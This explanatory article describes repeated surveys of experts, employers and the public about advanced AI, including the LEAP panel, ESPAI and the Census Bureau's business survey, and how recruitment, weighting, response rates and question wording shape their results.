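# Repeated surveys of what experts, industry and the public expect from advanced AI

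## What these surveys are and which ones exist

Several research groups, polling organisations and statistical agencies ask people what they expect from advanced artificial intelligence, and repeat the same questions at intervals so they can track how expectations change. They ask AI researchers and experienced forecasters when machines will match human workers, employers how they plan to use the technology, and the public whether it will help or harm them.

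Results from individual surveys agree poorly with one another. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of AI experts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, and their median answer was 2050 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The institute set a high bar for AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The date also assumed that most of the experts would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80%.

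In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, gives the results: 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, so about two thirds thought it was here or expected it by 2031. Cybernews used a looser definition of AGI, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. An online poll of 103 people is weak evidence about a whole field, but the early date has other support. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the central estimates from prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of future events, and from models that extrapolate computing power both fall in the 2030s.

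The gap can be just as wide inside one survey. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts, goes to researchers who have published in leading AI venues. In December 2024 they gave 2042 as the year by which "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) has a 50% chance of existing, and 2098, 56 years later, for the "full automation of labour". Both figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the results. AI Impacts defines HLMI as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defines full automation as the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. Many readers would take these for the same event.

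Repeating a survey helps because the year it reports depends on what respondents believe, how the question was worded and who happened to answer. A single survey cannot separate these effects. If the organisers later put the same questions to the same sort of people, subtracting the first result from the second cancels the effects of the wording and of who answered, provided those effects have stayed the same size. ESPAI's two questions show this. The date for HLMI went from 2059 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, by Portfolio's figures. The date for full automation went from 2164 to 2116, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, records, and then to 2098. The two dates were more than fifty years apart in every survey, but both moved earlier each time, so a reader can tell that researchers' answers moved closer without knowing which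 wording is right.

A phrase like "AGI" can come to mean something different to people who read about it every week, and inviting different researchers can change a survey's result even if nobody's opinion has changed.

### New people or the same people

A *wave* is one round of a repeated survey, and its *fieldwork* dates are the days on which people answer. A *repeated cross-section* puts the same questions to a newly drawn sample in each wave, while a *panel* goes back to a fixed group. Some members of any panel skip a wave or drop out, so a careful comparison of two waves uses only *matched respondents*, the people who answered the same question in both.

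If a survey asks three researchers in which year they expect AGI and they say 2040, 2050 and 2070, the median answer is 2050. A year later, the organisers sample three other researchers, who say 2035, 2045 and 2060, and the median is 2045. Opinion in the field may have moved by five years, or the second sample may have included more people who had always expected AGI soon. With two thousand respondents instead of three, chance matters much less and the group's trend becomes believable. But readers still cannot tell from the data whether any individual changed their mind, because the survey does not link a person's answers from one year to the next.

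Suppose the organisers instead survey Ana, Ben and Chloe again. Ana has moved to 2050, Ben has moved to 2040, and Chloe has kept her earlier answer. The middle answer is still 2050, so a cross-section with the same totals would have shown little change over the year. The panel shows that two people moved their answers by a decade each in opposite directions.

A panel's results can change simply because its members change. Suppose Chloe stops answering and the organisers replace her with Dev, who says 2035, while Ana and Ben repeat their old answers. The middle answer falls from 2050 to 2040, although no one has changed their mind. Comparing only Ana and Ben, who answered both times, gives the correct change of zero.

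A repeated cross-section is suited to measuring what a field as a whole expects, such as what AI researchers expect now, while a panel can show which people changed their views and by how much. Over time, a panel's members may stop being typical of their profession, partly because answering forecasting questions every month gives them practice that most of their colleagues don't have.

Three statistics recur in all of these surveys. The *median* is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. The *mean* is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. A *quantile* is the value below which a given share of the answers falls. A quarter of the answers fall below the 25% quantile, and the median is the 50% quantile. For Ana, Ben and Chloe's first answers, the median is 2050 and the mean is 2053. If Chloe had said 2500, the mean would have risen to 2197 but the median would have stayed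 at 2050, which is a good reason to prefer medians for dates.

Quantiles can also describe one person's uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for more than a single best guess about when AGI will arrive. The experts' typical answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, again assuming that it arrives before 2100. In such results, "the median expert" means the middle answer to that question, and the middle answers to different questions usually come from different people.

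### From one poll to standing surveys

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a single poll of AI experts in 2012 and 2013, asking when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. They wanted to find out how opinion was distributed at a time when some people worried about such machines and others dismissed them as science fiction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median answer of a 50% chance around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

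That result is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 from the spring of 2026, but the two groups of experts answered different questions, so the similarity doesn't show that expert opinion hardly moved in thirteen years. In ESPAI, where AI Impacts has kept the wording nearly fixed, the HLMI date moved from 2061 to 2042 between 2016 and the end of 2024.

AI Impacts ran ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *FAQ* on the method, the questions are almost identical across waves, apart from additions and small updates to task descriptions. The invited group has changed more. In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it widened the list to six venues, and respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. The 2024 analysis covers 1,580 people. ESPAI is a repeated cross-section because AI Impacts draws up a new list for each wave and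 reports results for the group, though some researchers have probably answered more than once.

In late 2019, between the first two ESPAI waves, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of machine-learning researchers. They recruited new respondents and also contacted people who had answered in 2016. This allowed an early comparison of the same researchers' forecasts a few years apart, which ESPAI's own design does not allow.

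The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to make that kind of comparison. Its 339 experts are highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters (people whose forecasts were very accurate in earlier geopolitical tournaments) and some 1,400 members of the US public. Panelists give numerical forecasts and explain them in writing. In the first three waves, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and together wrote over 460,000 words of explanation.

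LEAP is designed to run monthly and reached its tenth wave about a year after launch. Its questions vary from wave to wave. The first waves covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social effects. Later ones covered robotics, the economy, security, and AI's role in AI research. The ninth, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophic risk, cybercrime and democratic decline, and the tenth, from 16 June to 7 July, covered possible benefits (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). The institute repeated a question from the first wave only in the eighth, when it asked again how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040; 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both waves. The AGI date of 2050 also comes from the eighth wave, but there is no earlier LEAP answer to compare it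 with, so it can't show whether the panel's expectations have changed.

Of the two main expert surveys, LEAP surveys the same people each time, mostly with new questions, while ESPAI uses nearly the same questions with a new list of people. ESPAI is currently the better evidence for the claim that researchers now expect human-level AI sooner than they did ten years ago. LEAP should become more useful for this as the institute repeats more of its questions.

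ESPAI's weakness is the delay between collecting answers and publishing them, so the dates of fieldwork matter more than a report's publication year. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written in early 2026, therefore treats the 2047 date from the 2023 survey as the most recent large expert survey result, although newer answers had been collected about a year earlier.

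### Employers, the public and the kinds of question

Other organisations survey people with no special knowledge of AI research. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, and the World Economic Forum, which brings together large companies and governments, asks employers how they expect jobs to change. Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, tracks American public opinion on AI. The Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which is partly about whether people think AI systems could have feelings or deserve moral concern.

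| Survey | Who answers | Waves | Design | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | AI experts, superforecasters, US public | Wave 1 in summer 2025; wave 10 from 16 June to 7 July 2026 | Panel, mostly new questions each wave | Forecasts of quantities, dates and events |
| ESPAI | Authors from leading AI conferences and a journal | 2016, 2022, 2023, December 2024 | Repeated cross-section, nearly identical questions | Dates and probabilities for milestones; chances of good and bad outcomes |
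| Census Bureau, Business Trends and Outlook Survey | US businesses | AI questions since 2023 | Rotating panel of firms | Use of AI now, and expected use six months ahead |
| World Economic Forum, Future of Jobs Survey | Mostly large employers in many countries | Since 2016, every few years | Repeated cross-section | Expected changes in jobs and skills |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Repeated question on concern and excitement since 2021 | Samples from a standing panel, compared as groups | Attitudes, hopes and worries |
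| AIMS | US adults | Since 2021 | Repeated cross-section | Moral attitudes to AI, and expectations about its future |

The last column affects how the answers can be used later. Many LEAP questions come with *resolution criteria*, rules fixed in advance for deciding a question's outcome. In the ninth wave, for example, panelists forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after that wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. Without a rule this strict, the forecasters could argue afterwards about who had been right.

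ESPAI's long-range dates can't be tested this way in the near term. An employer that says it uses AI today is making a factual claim, which may be mistaken, rather than a forecast. Its plan for the next six months is a forecast, and can be checked against the same firm's later answer. People who tell Pew that AI worries them more than it excites them are describing how they feel, so later events can't prove their answers right or wrong, even if those answers change from year to year.

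The word "industry" regularly causes confusion because its meaning varies between surveys. In LEAP, it means people who work at AI companies, whom Murphy and colleagues treat as one category of expert alongside computer scientists, economists and policy professionals. AI Impacts compares ESPAI respondents in industry with those in academia, and both groups are researchers who publish on AI. In surveys of firms, "industry" means employers in general, such as retailers, hospitals, manufacturers and banks that buy AI tools or decide not to.

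These two groups know different things. An engineer at an AI company has some idea of what the next system will be able to do. A personnel director at an insurer knows whether the firm has the budget and staff to use it, but may know little about the system itself. If the engineer expects fast progress and the insurer plans no change in hiring, they don't necessarily disagree, because a capability can exist for years before most companies use it. "Industry expects" in a headline could refer to either group, so "AI-company staff" and "employers" are clearer terms.

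## How expert panels are recruited, weighted and kept together

The two main expert surveys use different definitions of an expert to build their *sampling frames*, the lists from which they choose people to invite. ESPAI's frame covers published AI researchers, while LEAP's covers people a policymaker would be likely to consult about AI, including economists and think-tank staff who may never have trained a model.

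### Who gets an invitation to LEAP

Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP's procedure in the Forecasting Research Institute's Working Paper 5. They began the list of computer scientists with the 200 most-cited authors in AI. Citations accumulate over a career, so that ranking favours senior people. The team therefore added 100 authors who had first published within the past twelve years, ranked by citations adjusted for the age of each paper. It also added the lead authors on the papers that reviewers had rated most highly at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR.

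The economists came from searches for the most-cited authors on AI, technological change and growth, and from the US Economic Experts Panel, a standing group of prominent economists.

To recruit from industry, the team listed core contributors to the models of about 20 leading AI developers. It chose the developers by the computing power behind their models and by their rank on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' comparisons of models' answers. It then picked engineers and researchers at random from private AI companies that had raised at least $500 million, such as Waymo and Databricks. The team had to leave out three of the ten best-funded companies because its database held no contact details for their staff.

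The policy list started from two published lists of think tanks, which gave 62 organisations or programmes. The team chose five researchers at random from each, or fewer where there weren't five. The team also invited the people on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI, and twelve joined.

These first lists held 1,773 names. To get enough respondents, the institute expanded them to 4,013 by adding professors from top-ranked computer science departments, people who had attended conferences on the economics of AI, and more staff from the companies already on the list. At think tanks where 10% or fewer had responded, it invited another 20 people.

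The institute also asked each person it invited to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. People tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do, and asking for both was a sensible way to counter that. These recommendations led to 172 more invitations. Recommended people had to fit one of the existing categories or have over 1,000 citations (300 for doctoral students and postgraduate researchers). This rule excluded only seven of those who enrolled.

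| Original list | Names at first | Names after expansion | Completed at least one survey | Share of expanded list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

The counts come from Murphy and colleagues, and the shares are calculated from them. The counts add up to 280 people, fewer than the panel's 339 experts. People who joined on a recommendation probably make up much of the difference. Even if all 339 belonged in the table, the overall share who took part would be only about 8%. Policy researchers were three times as likely to take part as people on the industry list.

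Superforecasters responded very differently, with 60 of the 67 invited taking part, although the institute pays them half as much per survey as it pays experts. They already forecast for pleasure or as a job, so their enthusiasm suggests that a taste for forecasting strongly influences who joins a panel like this, and that some of the experts who joined may share it.

Once experts enrol, the institute sorts them by their current employer, so a much-cited academic who has moved to an AI company counts as industry. The 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Of these, 54 of the economists and 41 of the computer scientists are professors. Only 20 of the 76 people from industry work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so a LEAP result for "industry" mostly reflects the views of people outside those five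 companies.

### Pay, effort and drop-out

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of twelve surveys, or about $167 per survey, while superforecasters receive about $83 per survey. Each survey has five or six questions, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on it, compared with 44 for the median expert. The real times are probably longer, because the survey software stops its clock when a person leaves the page, even to look something up. Based on the recorded times, experts earn about $227 an hour and superforecasters about $56. The institute also awards prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations.

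To remove people who made little effort, the institute excluded anyone who averaged under 15 minutes per survey and wrote fewer than ten words per explanation. It required both, since some panelists finish quickly only because they skip questions on which they have inside information. The rule excluded two experts.

Keeping experts on a panel is harder than getting them to answer conscientiously. According to Murphy and colleagues, the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second, then by only 4% from the second to the third. Many evidently decided after one survey that a monthly commitment was too much. Between the second and third waves, the number of economists fell least, by 1.7%, and the number of policy specialists fell most, by 7.2%.

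The 23% fall is hard to reconcile with the 277 expert respondents that Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports for the second wave, which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025. The first wave cannot have had many more than 339 experts, since that is how many completed at least one of the first three waves. A 23% fall from 339 would leave 261. If 277 is right, the fall was at most about 18%. The institute may have included people who answered only part of the survey in one figure but not the other. Either way, the panel lost around a fifth of its experts after one survey.

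The panel has held together better since. The Forecasting Research Institute counted 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both the first and eighth waves. At most 399 can have completed the first, so at least 66% of them were still answering about nine months later. Comparisons of the two waves have to allow for the third or so who weren't, since they may have held different views.

Keeping the same people also has a drawback, because the institute affects what they know. It gives every panelist the same background facts and past figures with each question, and when it reports results, it lets them compare their forecasts with other people's. This helps busy people answer sensibly. But averages of many forecasts tend to be accurate partly because different people make different mistakes, and Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the shared information could make the panelists'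 mistakes more alike.

### How the people who answered differed from those invited

A 7% response rate would matter little if the people who answered resembled those who didn't. The institute could check this for some traits because it had gathered information on everyone on its first lists.

| Trait | First lists | Wave 1 respondents | Respondents after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
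| Work at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Live in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Men | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| Postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Average years of experience | 14 | 12 | 13 |

Respondents were a little younger and less experienced than the people invited, and about as prominent. The top-cited computer scientists who took part averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for all those invited.

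The top two rows are more worrying. Effective Altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they will do the most good, and many people in it regard advanced AI as a serious danger. People labelled as part of the movement were twice as common among the respondents as on the lists. The label covers anyone whose employer has ever had funding ties to the movement, anyone who works on AI safety, and anyone who describes themselves as close to the movement. How people describe themselves is easier to find out if they enrolled than if they never replied, so part of the gap may come from how the institute measured it.

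Staff of the top AI labs, the companies whose models were trained with the most computing power, are the people most likely to know what the next systems can do. Their share of respondents was less than half their share of the lists.

### One step of raking

The institute corrects for these gaps by *raking*, which gives each respondent a weight and adjusts the weights one trait at a time until the sample matches known totals on every trait. It uses eight traits for its experts: age, experience, gender, continent, education, field, ties to Effective Altruism and employment at a top lab.

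For example, 28 of 100 respondents might have ties to Effective Altruism when the makeup of the invited group suggests that 14 should. Each of the 28 then gets a weight of 14/28 = 0.5, and each of the other 72 gets 86/72 ≈ 1.19. The weights still add up to 100, but respondents with ties now make up 14% of the weighted sample.

Now suppose that the question asks how likely some event is by 2040, and that people with ties to the movement say 40% while everyone else says 20%:

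- Without weights, the mean is 0.28 × 40 + 0.72 × 20 = 25.6%.
- With weights, it is 0.14 × 40 + 0.86 × 20 = 22.8%.

The next adjustment might be for lab employment. If 8% of the weighted sample works at a top lab and the target is 18%, analysts multiply the weights of lab staff by 18/8 = 2.25 and everyone else's by 82/92 = 0.89. A lab employee without ties to Effective Altruism then has a weight of 1.19 × 2.25 = 2.69. Someone with ties who works elsewhere has a weight of 0.5 × 0.89 = 0.45, so the lab employee's answer counts about six times as much.

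This adjustment will usually move the share with ties to Effective Altruism away from 14% again, because such ties are more common in some workplaces than in others. The procedure therefore goes through all the traits repeatedly until every share is close to its target. LEAP mostly reports medians, which can also be weighted. To find the weighted median, start from the lowest answer and add up the weights until they reach half of the total. The answer at that point is the weighted median.

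Weighting made little difference to the results in the first three waves. Murphy and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted medians on every question and divided the gap by the standard deviation of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they are spread. For the experts, the typical gap was zero in each wave, but the largest was 0.38 standard deviations, so weighting does occasionally matter. On a question where the forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a gap of that size would be nearly eight points.

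This is good evidence that the surplus of people with ties to Effective Altruism didn't distort those forecasts. But the questions were about the pace of AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption. People in the movement might differ more from other experts on the chance of a catastrophe, which LEAP first asked about in its ninth wave, so the institute would need to repeat the check for those forecasts.

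Weighting also makes results noisier. Lab staff were 8% of wave 1 respondents, probably fewer than 30 people, and weighting doubles that share. A few lab staff with unusual views can therefore shift the weighted result more than the unweighted one.

### What weights leave untouched

Raking can only correct for traits that the organisers have measured. Suppose half of the economists on a list think AI will assist with 40% of working hours by some date and the other half think 20%, so the true average is 30%. If 10% of the first group but only 5% of the second take the survey, the average answer will be 33%. Weighting by age, gender or employer won't bring it back to 30% unless one of those traits is correlated with the opinion.

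Something like this could easily happen in LEAP. An economist who thinks AI is a passing fashion has little reason to spend several hours a year forecasting it, while one who finds the subject fascinating might do it for much less than $167. The institute didn't weight by interest in AI or enjoyment of forecasting, and it would struggle to measure either in people who never reply.

Raking also can't show whether the organisers chose the right list. The institute takes its targets from its first lists, so weighting makes the respondents resemble those lists, including their gaps. Sixty per cent of the people on the lists live in North America and 14% in Asia, so the weighted results also lean towards North America. Staff at companies missing from the team's database have no influence on the targets.

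How to weight the fields is also a choice. The institute gives computer science, economics, industry and policy a quarter of the total weight each, although policy specialists make up 35% of the panel. There is no census of AI experts to show the right proportions. Equal quarters are a reasonable convention, but giving computer scientists half the weight would also be defensible, and would change the results wherever the fields disagree.

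### ESPAI's larger and less demanding survey

AI Impacts is less selective about whom it invites. In 2023 it wrote to every author it could reach from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, around 20,000 people. A doctoral student with one accepted paper got the same invitation as a famous professor. Its results therefore reflect the views of AI researchers in general, while LEAP's reflect those of a smaller, more prominent group that includes other professions.

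The survey takes about 15 minutes, and in 2023 AI Impacts paid respondents $50 each. The organisers announced it in advance and sent many reminders. In 2022, reminders roughly doubled the response rate, from 8–9% after the first invitations to about 17% after several more messages.

The response rate has fallen with every survey, from about 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in the latest. The 2023 rate was twice LEAP's, which is unsurprising because the survey takes fifteen minutes and LEAP requires a monthly commitment.

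To fit in more questions, AI Impacts puts most ESPAI questions to a random 5–50% of respondents, so each result usually rests on far fewer people than the survey's total. In 2023, a question that went to 5% would have reached about 140 people. Choosing them at random avoids biasing the answers, but the smaller samples increase random error.

ESPAI's organisers look for bias mainly by comparing groups. In 2023 they looked up demographic details for a large number of people who hadn't responded. Women were about two thirds as likely as average to take part, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Since women were about a tenth of the people invited, the effect on the overall result is small. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond. They expected high-level machine intelligence earlier and gave higher chances of disaster,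 so a survey balanced on this trait would have reported earlier dates and more risk. Murphy and colleagues point out that surveys of this kind, unlike LEAP, have generally not used such information to weight their results.

### The dispute over who answers ESPAI

The argument about ESPAI's respondents is mostly about one result. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI will lead to human extinction or something comparably bad was at least 5%. Critics object that most of the people invited never responded, and that researchers who worry about AI had more reason to respond. They also suspect that the survey leans towards the views of its funders.

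AI Impacts replies that its response rate is normal. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. Another large survey of AI researchers, published in 2025 by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues, got 4%. These comparisons suggest that ESPAI was not unusually badly run, but they do little to answer the worry about bias, because a typical response rate still leaves the views of most people invited unknown.

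AI Impacts has better evidence on whether people quit once they see what the survey is about. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions had been among the least worried.

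That calculation works because few people dropped out. It doesn't work for the 85% who never took part, because a group that large could move the median to almost any value. AI Impacts relies on indirect evidence for that group.

In 2022 AI Impacts tested whether recognising the organisers affected people's willingness to respond. It sent invitations with different names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its warnings about AI. Response rates showed no pattern that looked like more than chance. AI Impacts admits this was not a careful experiment, because it was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

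The most persuasive check groups respondents by how much they had thought about the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% said it was a particular interest. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" again gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. A campaign by worried researchers to fill in the survey therefore can't explain the result, which holds even without the people most likely to join one.

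That check could miss a subtler bias. Even respondents who had barely considered the subject chose to spend fifteen minutes on it, while colleagues who think such forecasts are worthless may have deleted the email. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Only twelve people out of tens of thousands used it. Two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as attention shifting from present problems to long-term risks. Twelve answers are too few to show how common that motive is.

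Most of these checks also concern the extinction answers. They are less useful for judging the dates for high-level machine intelligence, which could be biased even if the 5% is sound. AI Impacts suggests testing both by offering a random group of people much more than $50 and seeing whether the extra respondents give different answers. If they did, the organisers could estimate how far the reluctant majority differs from those who respond readily.

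In response to concerns about its sponsors, AI Impacts says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone. Much of the survey's funding goes to paying respondents, and the organisers argue that it would be odd to spend some $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to benefit a funder. That is a good reply to the charge of slanting the answers, but funders and organisers who share a concern about AI can also influence a survey through the subjects they think worth asking about. Even if the replies are counted honestly, a survey with several questions on extinction will generate headlines about extinction.

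LEAP is open to the same suspicion because Open Philanthropy partly funded its first report. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker with close links to Effective Altruism, a movement whose members were over-represented among LEAP's respondents. But the institute disclosed the imbalance and corrected for it. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for arguing that AI will change society slowly, also co-wrote the report.

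## How employers are asked about AI

Choosing the right experts matters less in surveys of employers, because each executive answers mainly for one firm. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They argue that nobody, including technologists and professional forecasters, knows enough to predict what AI will do in every part of the economy. But a finance director may have a fair idea of what will happen in one company, and researchers can combine many such answers.

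Surveys of firms rarely mention AGI. Organisers ask firms whether they use AI now, whether they expect to use it soon, and how it has affected or will affect staff numbers and productivity (usually measured as sales per employee). The US Census Bureau asks firms about the next six months. Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, which run the CFO Survey, ask finance chiefs mostly about the coming year. The Bank of England asks about the next three years in its Decision Maker Panel. The World Economic Forum looks further ahead than most in its Future of Jobs Survey, about five years.

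Adding up firms' answers has problems that a bigger sample won't fix. Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge that executives can't report on companies that don't exist yet, some of which will create jobs because of AI. Executives who know their own budgets well may also misjudge what AI systems will be able to do in three years. If they all err in the same direction, their mistakes won't cancel out.

### How the Census Bureau's question changed

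The Business Trends and Outlook Survey represents all US businesses with employees, except farms, and produces results every two weeks, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2025). From September 2023 to October 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, it began asking about use in any business function. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could answer no to the earlier question but should answer yes to the new one.

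| Period | Wording | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Any business function | 17–20% |
| July 2026 | Any business function | 22% |

The first three figures come from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank. The range for winter and spring comes from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

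The almost fivefold increase between the top and bottom rows, over two and a half years, overstates the growth in AI use, because about seven percentage points of it appeared within weeks, when the question changed. The independent analyst Dror Poleg fitted a trend to the answers on the old wording and found that use had been rising by 4.4 percentage points a year since August 2024 (Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*). At that pace, use would have risen by about half a point between early October and late November. The new wording probably accounts for nearly all the rest of the seven-point jump.

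It is safest to measure growth separately before and after the question wording changed, because the two versions measure different things. Use rose under both, from 4.6% to 10% in about 20 months with the old wording and from about 17% to 22% in eight months with the new wording, and both increases reflect real growth.

A single long series requires an assumption about how many firms would have said yes to the broader question in earlier years. The new wording raised the result from 10% to 17.3%, which is a factor of 1.73 or an addition of 7.3 points. Applied to the start of 2024, the two corrections give:

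- 4.6% × 1.73 ≈ 8%, so that use on the broad definition roughly doubled by November 2025.
- 4.6% + 7.3 ≈ 12%, so that it grew by less than half.

European data give some support to multiplying. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey that covers firms' use of AI both in production and for any purpose. The gap between these two measures is wider in countries where more firms use AI in production, though it might develop differently within one country over time.

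Correcting one survey's results with a ratio from another is also unreliable. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that about five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. Its economists applied that ratio to the 7% of US firms that used AI in production in early 2025, and projected that 34% used it for some purpose. When the Census Bureau then began asking about use for any purpose, the figure was only 17%. The economists suspect that the remaining gap comes largely from how the question is asked. Eurostat shows firms a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, while the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples. A list can remind people of software that they don't usually think of as AI.

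The old wording had misled researchers. Surveys of workers suggested that 35–40% of Americans used AI in their jobs, while the Census Bureau was reporting that 5–7% of firms used it. Several early papers concluded that businesses were slow to adopt AI, but economists at the St. Louis Fed attributed most of the gap to measurement.

### Counting firms and counting workers

Most businesses are small, and small businesses use AI less than large ones. A survey's result therefore depends on whether it counts a corner shop and a national supermarket chain equally or weights each by its number of staff.

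Suppose an economy has 100 firms. Ninety have 10 employees each, and 16 of these firms use AI. The other ten have 250 employees each, and four of these firms use AI.

- Counted by firm, 16 + 4 = 20 of the 100 firms use AI, or 20%.
- The small firms that use AI employ 16 × 10 = 160 people and the large ones employ 4 × 250 = 1,000. Together they have 1,160 of the economy's 3,400 workers, so the rate weighted by employment is 34%.

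*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The first figure is the better guide to how many businesses have taken up the technology. The second shows what share of employees work at firms that use it, which matters more for predicting effects on jobs. It doesn't show how many people use AI themselves, because all 5,000 employees of a company are counted even if only its marketing team has tried it.

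Weighting can also hide or exaggerate a change. The Census Bureau reported that AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026. Such growth raises the share of firms using AI only modestly, because these firms are a minority, but it raises the employment-weighted share more.

Yotzov and colleagues report a far higher figure, 78% of US firms, for November 2025. They weight their US, British and German results by employment. The US figures don't support the St. Louis Fed economists' suggestion that this weighting explains much of the difference from the official surveys. Weighting raises the Census rate for almost the same months from 18% to 32%, which still leaves a gap of 46 points.

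Other differences in survey design must explain most of that gap. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing, as well as the text generators most people now associate with AI. They also asked what the business "currently" uses, while the Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks. The respondents may also differ, since about 70% of their US respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers.

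Britain has a similar gap. The official Business Insights and Conditions Survey found that 23% of firms used AI, according to *Generative AI* (2026) on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, while the Decision Maker Panel found 71%. The panel samples only firms with at least ten employees, and conference slides by Yotzov and colleagues put the median firm at about 250 employees. Neither figure is a mistake, but a reader who took the 23% from an old article and the 71% from a new one would wrongly conclude that AI use had surged.

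### What executives expect AI to do to jobs

The Bank of England has run the Decision Maker Panel with King's College London and the University of Nottingham since August 2016 (Bank of England, *Monthly Decision Maker Panel data*, 2026). A team telephones firms to confirm who holds which position, then moves the executives to a monthly online survey. The Tribune's *UK firms lower expected price increases to 3.7% over next year* (2026) reports that 1,993 businesses responded to the survey of 4 to 18 September 2026.

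The panel supplied the British answers for Yotzov and colleagues. The American answers came from the Atlanta Fed's monthly Survey of Business Uncertainty, and the German and Australian ones from similar panels. Unlike LEAP, the British and American panels do not pay their members. The researchers see this as an advantage, because paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups attract impostors, who made up to 80% of respondents in one study they cite. A central bank can check who its respondents are, and executives have reasons other than payment to stay on good terms with it.

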